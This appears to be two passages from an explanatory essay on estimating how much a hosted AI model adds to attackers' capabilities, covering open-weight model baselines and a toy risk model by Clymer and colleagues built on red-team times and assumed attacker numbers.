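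The assistant may help such a group much less than this, because the group can hire experts or run an open-weight model on its own computers. The UK AI Security Institute found in 2026 that two recent open-weight models performed about as well on cyberattacks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The baseline estimate of what attackers could do without the assistant should include those open models. That baseline will keep rising as new open models appear, so the uplift from a hosted model may shrink while the total danger grows.

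Clymer and colleagues call theirs a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. They still prefer it to having no model, and the invented example gives them some support by showing which guesses could reverse the decision. They also warn that combining cautious assumptions could produce false alarms and burden developers for little benefit. If a developer publishes only the final figure, readers can't tell which of these errors is larger. If the developer also publishes the range of red-team times, the assumed hours and number of attackers, and the groups left out, others can redo the calculation with their own guesses.
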